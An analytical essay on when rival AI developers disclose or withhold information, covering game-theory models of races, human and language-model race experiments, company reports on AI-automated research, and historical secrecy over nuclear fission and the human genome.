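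In a summary of their work for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong's model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path ahead. This is plausible, but companies also invest in safety because customers want reliable products, a motive neither model includes. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

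### Announcing progress to discourage a rival

Both models assume that capabilities are either secret or public, so the racers cannot choose whether to publish. In the manuscript of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to later research. Economists who study commercial research races have examined the choice more closely, but their models leave out disasters.

Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, describes two companies that must each reach a halfway result, scored from 0 to 1, before deciding whether to pay to finish the project. The first to reach it, the leader, can keep its result secret or publish it in a form that the follower can check. If the leader publishes, a follower with a weaker result can copy part of the leader's work. Publishing also shows the follower that the leader means to continue, because a company that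 had abandoned the project would have no reason to publish.

Suppose that finishing costs 0.4, and that a finished product earns only 60% of its value if it has a competitor. A follower that thinks the leader has quit will finish with any halfway result, however poor. If it knows the leader is continuing, it will finish only with a result of at least one third. Publishing can therefore drive out a follower that scored 0.2. But if the leader scored 0.6 and publishing lets the follower close half of the gap, the follower moves up to 0.4 and stays in, so the leader has helped a competitor it hoped to drive out.

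This is why Gill finds that leaders sometimes publish promising results but hide very good ones, which would help a follower too much. They do this when the finished products compete weakly and finishing costs a moderate amount. Leaders hide more when disclosure would help the rival more. If finishing is cheap, nothing will deter the follower, so the leader stays silent. If finishing is very expensive, publication reliably deters the follower, however much it helps them.

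The most relevant case for AI is probably strong competition at moderate cost. The follower then assumes that a silent leader is still competing, so publishing would not change the follower's belief and could only help it catch up. AI companies likewise need little convincing that their rivals are still competing. In the journal version, which treats the race as a patent contest, Gill (2008) also finds that a leader can sometimes deter its rival without disclosing anything.

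A larger prize also discourages disclosure. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, companies hide their interim discoveries once the reward for winning is high enough, which slows innovation overall. This suggests that believing they are in a winner-takes-most race would itself make developers more secretive about discoveries rivals could use.

Companies still have reasons to announce progress. Gill cites earlier work in which companies disclose results to convince investors of their prospects. *Some like it free* suggests that an innovator may even give technology away so that its rivals wait and imitate it instead of racing. This seems unlikely to calm an AI race, because a company that expects the winner to take nearly everything would expect to gain little by waiting.

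An announcement can discourage rivals only if they believe it. Software companies have often announced products long before they were ready. Gill reports that of 123 important programs announced between 1985 and 1995, 22% took at least a year to reach the market, and competitors accused Microsoft of announcing software it had not yet developed. Rivals can dismiss a bare claim. A working demonstration or a detailed technical account is more convincing, but the detail that proves the claim may also show rivals how to match it. AI companies can partly avoid this problem by releasing a model through a paid service, which lets rivals test what it does without seeing how the company built it.

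Even a convincing announcement can spur a rival on instead of deterring it. Deterrence works best against a follower that is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the example of Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The satellite proved Soviet progress beyond doubt, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. Similarly, Gill notes a model in which news of a rival's progress spurs on a company that has already reached the same stage.

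Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss a claim that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made without proof in the same month, that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information might have prevented the build-up. But the episode doesn't fit their model well, because the US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and in the model a rival that believes it is far behind eases off. Honest figures might well have calmed the Americans, but they would have done so by showing that the Soviet lead did not exist.

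### How close the developers are

AI developers appear to be very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one capability score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasts about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the analysis to early July 2026.

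These leads may be too small to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so seven weeks of progress is roughly two points. The uncertainty in a single model's score is larger than that. Among models released in late 2025, it gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. These figures show that the two companies were close, but not which was ahead.

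Larger gaps are easier to see. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. But at a rate of 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take over six months, so converting a score gap into months gives only a rough idea of a lead.

The most dangerous situation in either model is a decisive race between close rivals who know they are close. So far the AI race has not looked decisive. Companies have taken the lead and lost it within weeks, and none has won anything final by leading, so publishing test scores has probably done little harm. That could change if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a company slightly ahead could use its better model to pull further away. The race might then become much more decisive while the companies are still close and know it.

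Nobody has converted index points into the units of either model, so the models can indicate the direction of an effect but not its size. Some of their assumptions also don't fit today's companies well. In both models, developers' capabilities are independent and random, which produces many wide gaps. Real developers hire from one another and read much of the same research, so wide gaps at the top are rarer. Since publicity makes a race safer mainly by revealing wide gaps, the models probably overstate its benefits for AI.

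In both models, each racer also chooses its safety level only once, and the race has a single finish. A real company can change its precautions every month in response to its rivals, and may hold back in the hope that they will too. In the models, precautions always slow a racer down, which is probably not true of methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic revealed in September 2026

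A released model's test scores don't show how much AI is speeding up work inside the company that made it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that measuring this speedup would take evidence from inside the companies. Two companies published such evidence in September.

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in more than half of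 the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest.

Anthropic followed on 17 September. Its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated each one was.

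These disclosures were voluntary, and they gave information about each company's position in the part of the race that may matter most. But OpenAI counted hours of agents' work and Anthropic rated tasks, so the two measures cannot be compared. A rival reading both would learn that the two companies are automating research quickly, but not which is ahead or by how much.

Such figures could still affect how others race by making the finish seem near. In their 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid and certain progress can create unnecessary risk by making developers think that small leads matter more than they do. Their example was the excitement over language models when experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but the warning still applies. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is alarming to a competitor even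 if nobody outside Anthropic knows how much faster its research is going.

Deterrence does not seem a likely motive for either company. OpenAI said it wanted to inform the public and encourage others to disclose, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar measurements. As the companies released their figures, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A company trying to scare off its rivals would hardly ask them to slow down together, although one that thought it was ahead might welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead. Impressive figures also help attract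 investors, whatever the stated reason for publishing them.

One part of OpenAI's post would be useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. A rival that had heard only about the restriction might have thought OpenAI was slowing down much more than it was.

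According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements and to have independent evaluators monitor key ones. Outside checks would make the figures more believable, and a common method would let the public compare companies. It would also let each company see how close its rivals are, far more precisely than it can now. If the companies found that they were level, and by then believed that a few weeks' lead could decide the race, that knowledge might lead them to take more risks.

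## When can rivals keep exchanging information without an enforcer?

Most of the models so far give each developer a single decision, but real developers deal with one another repeatedly. If one hides information now, its rival may stop sharing later. That threat can keep two rivals sharing even when each would gain in the short run by staying quiet. How well it works depends on how much each developer values future exchanges, and a race can make them value those exchanges very little.

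### Sharing today to hear more tomorrow

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once a month, with new payoffs. Each gets R = 3 if both tell and P = 1 if neither does, and a developer that keeps quiet while the other tells gets T = 5. Each developer's rule is to keep telling until the other withholds something and then never tell again.

Let w be the weight A puts on the next round, meaning how much a payoff next month is worth to it compared with the same payoff now. If A always tells, it gets R every month, which is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, or R/(1 − w) in total. If A withholds, it gets T once and P in every later month, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Telling is at least as good when

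w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

Two things reduce w. First, developers value a later benefit slightly less than an immediate one, so we count a benefit next month as 0.95 of the same benefit this month. Second, next month's exchange matters only if the race is still open, because a developer that has already won isn't harmed if its rival stops disclosing. If the race has a 10% chance of being won each month, w is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and both developers keep disclosing. The exchange breaks down when that chance exceeds about 47%. At 50%, for example, w is 0.475.

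A race can also raise the reward for keeping quiet. If one month's silence might decide who wins, T could be 12 instead of 5, which raises the threshold to 9/11, or about 0.82. Developers can still keep sharing when the monthly chance of a decisive finish is 10%, but sharing now breaks down at about 14%. Because w and T reflect what the developers expect, an exchange can end just because they come to believe the finish is nearer, even if nothing else has changed.

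Not knowing exactly when the race will end also helps developers keep exchanging information. If both knew the final month, neither would have a reason to disclose anything that month, since there would be no later exchange to protect. Each would foresee this and keep quiet the month before, and so on back to the start.

Permanent silence is the harshest response available to a rival that can only withhold information, and it hurts that rival too. A milder response may not deter withholding. If B stopped sharing for one month and then resumed, A would gain 2 by withholding and lose 2 a month later, so A would benefit from withholding at any weight below 1. Two months of silence would be enough to deter A at a weight of 0.855.

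Meeting the threshold makes lasting exchange possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two developers that each expect the other to stay silent will both stay silent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a theory of repeated play still has to explain how the players settle on cooperation. Developers that already share can do this more easily, since each has seen the other share.

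### When nobody notices the silence

A developer can retaliate against a rival for withholding information only if it notices the omission. A promised monthly report that never arrives is an obvious breach, but if the rival finds five jailbreaks and reports four, the report looks normal.

Let q be the chance that a month's withholding comes to light. Withholding gains A an extra T − R each month until B notices. After that, A loses R − P in every later month, which is worth w(R − P)/(1 − w). Telling is therefore better when

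q × w(R − P)/(1 − w) ≥ T − R.

At a weight of 0.855, for the exchange to last, B must notice at least 17% of the months in which A withholds something if T = 5, and at least 76% if T = 12. The table also includes a third case, in which A gains almost nothing by withholding. R is 3 and P is 1 in all three cases, and the match between payoffs and kinds of information is a guess.

| What the developers exchange | T | Weight needed on the next month | Monthly chance of a decisive finish at which sharing breaks down | Share of withholding a rival must notice, if that chance is 10% |
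|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about criminals | 3.2 | 0.09 | 90% | 2% |
| Jailbreak fixes | 5 | 0.5 | 47% | 17% |
| Research methods that would speed up a rival | 12 | 0.82 | 14% | 76% |

Rivals could keep exchanging warnings about criminals almost to the end of a race, even if they rarely checked on each other. They could keep sharing powerful research methods only if the end was far off and they monitored each other closely. Rivals may eventually learn about a hidden research advance from a released product, but they may never learn about a near miss that a company's staff keep quiet about, so the threat of retaliation does little to make companies disclose near misses.

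A rival may also wrongly suspect withholding, because a developer that reports nothing may have found nothing. If the chance of such a mistake is 5% each month, the rule of permanent retaliation would end an honest exchange after 20 months on average. Forgiving more readily would prevent this, but it would also reduce the penalty for real withholding.

### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

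Trading information for information works best when both sides have something to offer. A developer far ahead may have little to learn from its rival. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a trade in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

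In the model, two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI through research. Any discovery new to both states might be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody can tell in advance which discovery it will be. Research also causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. The leader continues, and whenever it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends permanently and the states go back to racing. While the pact lasts, the leader is certain to finish first and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

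When the prize is large, the pact can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one example, the state that finishes first gains 1 per period from then on, and the state that finishes second loses 4. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it.

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
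- If it is two behind, both states keep to the pact.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact. Keeping one more discovery to itself gives the leader an advantage worth 0.45 per period, and it no longer worries enough about what the laggard would do in return.

In this example, even a distant laggard has reason to keep doing research, because ordinary discoveries are valuable even to the loser. In the model, a period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25, including the accidents it can expect to cause itself, but brings a 40% chance of a discovery worth about 8.6 over time. Research is therefore worthwhile even with no hope of winning. If ordinary discoveries were worth much less, a laggard far enough behind would drop out without any pact, but if they were worth much more, the states could not avoid a race whatever the gap between them.

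A larger prize can make this pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for finishing second from 4 to 1, the leader prefers to withhold its discoveries at every gap, because it has less to lose if the race resumes. In the monthly game, raising T only increased the temptation to withhold discoveries. Here, higher stakes also give the leader, who decides whether to share, more to fear from a breakdown. High stakes can therefore support disclosure, but only if the leader thinks it could still lose.

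Paying the laggard to stay out often works less well than sharing discoveries with it. With payments, the gap keeps growing until the leader can stop paying without fear, and a laggard that expects this will not agree to stop racing. Sharing preserves "the laggard's threat to resume racing", according to the summary of *The IAEA Solution*. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also compensate the laggard by letting it use the leader's technology without revealing how it works. That would probably have the same weakness as money, since the laggard would still be falling behind in its own research.

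Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side cannot monitor the other. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would expose it. The pact can still hold if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are frequent or damaging enough, because secret research is then not worthwhile. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but an honest leader may have a run of bad luck and nothing to share, which the laggard cannot distinguish from cheating. Stafford and Trager suggest that being able to cheat a little might even help, by making laggards more willing to join.

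The leading AI companies are probably too close together for such a pact. Since the median lead lasts about seven weeks, each company has good reason to think it could be ahead soon and little reason to accept the laggard's role. A company several months behind might accept it, but the leader would have little reason to offer the pact unless it feared that the laggard would cause an accident. The pact also requires much more than disclosure, because the laggard must stop competing for the main prize. And it assumes that both sides can count discoveries, but Stafford and Trager leave open how anyone would measure research gains in practice.

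### Telling only if the other tells

The monthly exchange and the pact both depend on what happens later. Conditional disclosure, which DiGiovanni and Clifton analysed in 2022, can work even if the developers never deal with each other again. Each developer commits in advance to reveal its information only if the other does. A developer that refuses then learns nothing, so it can't get T, the payoff for keeping quiet while its rival tells. It gets R = 3 if both tell and P = 1 if neither does, so it does better by telling.

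Such a commitment is hard to make believable. Duclaux and colleagues study an extreme case in which computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma and each can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A more flexible one cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that two of these flexible programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, provided they can search through long enough proofs. In these games a "program" can also stand for something like a company's bylaws, if the other side can inspect them and the company is bound to follow them.

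Companies can't inspect each other that thoroughly, so Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs with only partial information about how their opponent works. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable and cooperative programs more likely to spread. But the programs only had to choose between two actions, not judge whether a document was complete.

The payoffs determine how reliable the checking must be. Suppose A tries to cheat and B's check catches it with probability d. If B catches the attempt, neither developer reveals anything and A gets P; otherwise A gets T. A gains nothing by cheating if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is also the threshold for w. The check must catch at least half of all attempts when T = 5 and 82% when T = 12. Good verification can deter cheating even when few exchanges remain, so conditional disclosure is most useful near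 the end of a race, when retaliation is no longer an effective threat.

Some disclosures are much easier to verify than others. A developer that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model within minutes. It can't test an accident report this way, because only the company that had the accident holds the records. Even a careful inspection of what a company discloses can't prove that it disclosed everything. A neutral party could hold both companies' reports and release them at the same moment, but this would only solve the problem of who discloses first. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, they avoided part of the problem because each produced its own findings about the other instead of having to trust the other's account.

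### Promises that rivals can punish

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model to examine when promises to act safely would survive among many competitors. Players in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out the best strategy. In most of the paper's examples, 100 players meet in pairs and race for about 100 rounds towards a large prize. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and costs less, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

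Without promises or punishment, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Two unsafe players reach the prize sooner than two safe ones, and at this speed they do better on average if that chance is below 33%. Above 78%, safe play is better for the pair and spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all played safe, but players copy the unsafe strategy because it beats a safe rival.

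Han and colleagues then let players promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one player keeps the promise and the other breaks it, the first can punish the second by slowing it down, but loses some speed itself. The most successful of these players are safe towards anyone who makes the promise, punish those who break it, and act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to make it.

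These players dominate in the lower part of the middle range. At higher risks, players act safely without a promise. Below 33%, players who make no promises and openly take risks dominate. Promises therefore survive where the risk is high enough to make mutual caution worthwhile but too low for each player to be cautious alone.

Promises also depend on punishment that slows the punisher less than the promise-breaker. In one case, punishing reduces the promise-breaker's speed by 1 and the punisher's by only 0.3, and safe behaviour is common in the middle range. If punishing slows both equally, some players make the promise and break it. Results are similar when an outside institution punishes instead of rivals, but the players then have an enforcer.

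In an earlier paper on positive and negative incentives, Han and the same three colleagues considered punishing unsafe behaviour whether or not anyone had promised to avoid it. They report that such punishment can also suppress risk-taking when the chance of disaster is below 33%, even though the racers would gain from taking the risk. They call this over-regulation. But their measure of welfare counts only the racers' gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed other people, society would want caution at lower levels of risk.

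AI developers can easily punish a rival that breaks a promise to share by no longer sharing with it. This would slow the rival down only if it had been relying on what they shared, so it would work best against a developer that learns a lot from the others. The model also assumes that players see when a partner has broken its promise. Promises about safety reports would be harder to police, because a rival may not notice when a report leaves out a jailbreak.

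### How people behave in a simulated race

Two 2026 experiments put people, and then language models, into a race where they could respond to each other's moves, but neither measured disclosure. Players chose between safe and unsafe development, and after every round they saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk, so they had nothing to withhold. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, which removed the main reason to warn a rival. The results can suggest whether people respond to recklessness with recklessness, but not whether they would hide an accident or share a fix.

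*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. They played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an expected total of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points (£2), and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round.

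Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player who had always chosen unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. One who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what the experimenters had predicted before collecting data. From the second round on, both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, with a negligible difference between them (Cohen's d, which measures a gap in standard deviations, was −0.03). The 10% group, which the experimenters added after seeing how people behaved in the first two, chose it 64% of the time. That group differed modestly from each of the others (d of 0.32 to 0.34), and the differences were only just statistically significant after correction for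 multiple comparisons. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

Knowing that the danger was high did not make most people cautious. Behavior did not differ between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, even though two players who were always unsafe could expect about 27 points each at 60% and only about 7 at 90%.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The experimenters had not planned this analysis, and part of the effect may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In a separate analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly missed statistical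 significance (p = 0.057). People whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose unsafe later.

The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people act less safely, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

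To explain the pattern, the experimenters built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Two always make the same choice, and the other two open with either a safe or an unsafe choice and then copy the rival's last move. In the model's main setting, always choosing unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to open unsafely and then copy, and at 90% it is to open safely and then copy. The copying strategies are a more forgiving version of the rule in the monthly game. If developers treat disclosure the same way, one company's silence could lead others to stop sharing, but a company that resumed could also bring them back.

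### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did, so even a model with a near-human average, such as GPT-5.4-nano at 54%, was not a good substitute for a group of people.

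The models also responded to rivals in different ways. The rival's last move best predicted what people did next, and the same was true of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players was a better predictor. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest. This fits the payoffs, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones when the maximum risk is 10% and far worse when it is 90%.

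Pham and colleagues also told models to play executives with different appetites for risk. The boldest description produced a share of unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points higher than the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A model's choices in this game may therefore reflect its prompt more than how competitors behave.

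It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With the boldest descriptions, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices move a player forward, so the most reckless players end up in front. The human experiment has the same problem, because a player's position also depended on its earlier choices. Neither experiment gave randomly chosen players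 a head start, which would have separated the effect of being behind from the effect of having played safe.

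## Did rivals in earlier technology races keep disclosing?

Unlike the players in those experiments, scientists and governments in earlier technology races had to decide what to reveal, and not all chose secrecy. Physicists stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission, but the scientists sequencing the human genome published sooner once a rival appeared. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had.

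### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Before the Second World War, physicists published their discoveries about the atomic nucleus, and their rivals built on them. Lew Kowarski, who worked in Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II* that he kept up with Enrico Fermi's work by reading the journals. Scientists sometimes held back results for a time, partly so that nobody could use a hint to beat them to the next discovery. In December 1938, chemists in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might be used to supply a city with power or to make a bomb that could destroy it.

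Physicists disagreed about what kind of race this had started. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would get a bomb. Fermi, Niels Bohr and the Paris team thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one. Weart, who reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that the French believed they were in a race to publish first. They thought scientists everywhere were working hard on the question, although only one other group, at Columbia University in New York, was doing a similar experiment.

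On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later cable a proposal to keep such results secret. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear physics laboratory was probably studying fission, but he did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had meanwhile found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately, so physicists would have kept disclosing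 to one another, but only within that group.

Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Bohr went along with the plan but doubted it would work. Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. The team also expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American press release had announced that the Washington group found the neutrons first. That group had seen a different kind of neutron, which appears some seconds after fission and which Szilard considered harmless to discuss.

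The plan resembled a stag hunt in which cooperating meant keeping quiet together, and one laboratory's refusal was enough to end it. Szilard wanted the Americans to hold out anyway. He reasoned that Joliot would eventually have to join, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. The same threat sustains exchange in the monthly game, but the Americans never tested it. George Pegram, the senior physicist who decided for Columbia, judged secrecy hopeless, and the group published. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

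After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. Pegram now changed his mind about secrecy and asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare form of hydrogen they tried to use instead. The secrecy also kept Fermi's result from friendly scientists in France and Britain, who favoured the same form of hydrogen. Weart thinks the result could have changed their approach.

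In June 1940 the *Physical Review* still printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. Its two authors had not seen the connection with fission, but scientists as far away as Britain saw it and protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

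Breit succeeded partly because beliefs had changed. German troops were defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan was also easier to carry out than Szilard's. It needed agreement from American editors rather than rival laboratories abroad, and nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of one journal. Like Szilard's, it protected credit, because Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates.

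Whether scientists in a race gain by publishing depends on what they are racing for. Joliot thought he was competing for credit, which rewards publishing first, but by mid-1940 the Americans thought they were competing for a weapon and would gain by keeping their results secret. An AI developer may likewise publish a lot while it believes it is competing for customers and investors, then hide the same kind of result once it believes it is competing for survival.

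### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed the secrecy about fission. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and by 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb too.

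Americans had also not responded to Flerov's own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the American physicist Herbert York recounting what he heard from Igor Golovin, who worked in the Soviet programme. Golovin said the complete lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the United States was developing a bomb. The account is third-hand, but it describes the same inference.

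Flerov could draw that inference because he knew what the journals should have contained. The public usually lacks such knowledge about AI companies, which is one reason silence about near misses doesn't lead to unravelling. Researchers at rival developers, however, know roughly what others ought to be finding, and they would probably notice if a company that regularly published on a subject suddenly stopped.

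The missing articles suggested that someone was building a bomb, but did not show how. Secrecy had protected technical facts, such as the measurement of carbon, but had revealed position information. To avoid this, a developer would have to stop publishing before it had anything important to hide, or keep publishing minor results afterwards.

Flerov's letter was probably only one influence on the Soviet decision to investigate a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, emphasises espionage. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. More intelligence arrived, including some about German work, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered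 scientists to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. The project became a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

The missing articles may have been more believable than the stolen report in one respect. An enemy trying to mislead a reader could forge a document more easily than it could keep a whole subject out of several journals. But wartime silence was ambiguous, because the physicists could have been busy with other military work, such as radar.

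Secrecy also came too late to keep some useful work from rivals. Around the start of the war, Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a paper on critical mass, the amount of material that an explosive chain reaction needs, though he had wondered whether he should. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used it to show that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists used the same paper to arrive at a figure of 10 kilograms.

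### The human genome, 1996 to 2001

The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, was unusually open even before it had a serious rival. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the heads of its largest laboratories agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. The stated aim was to encourage research, but *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) cites an argument that the rule was also meant to discourage gene patents. Compliance was not entirely voluntary, since laboratories that broke the rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for grants.

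In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, announced that they would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project had been aiming for 2005. The two projects competed for scientific credit and control of valuable data. Losing could damage a business or a reputation, but it did not threaten anyone with conquest or extinction.

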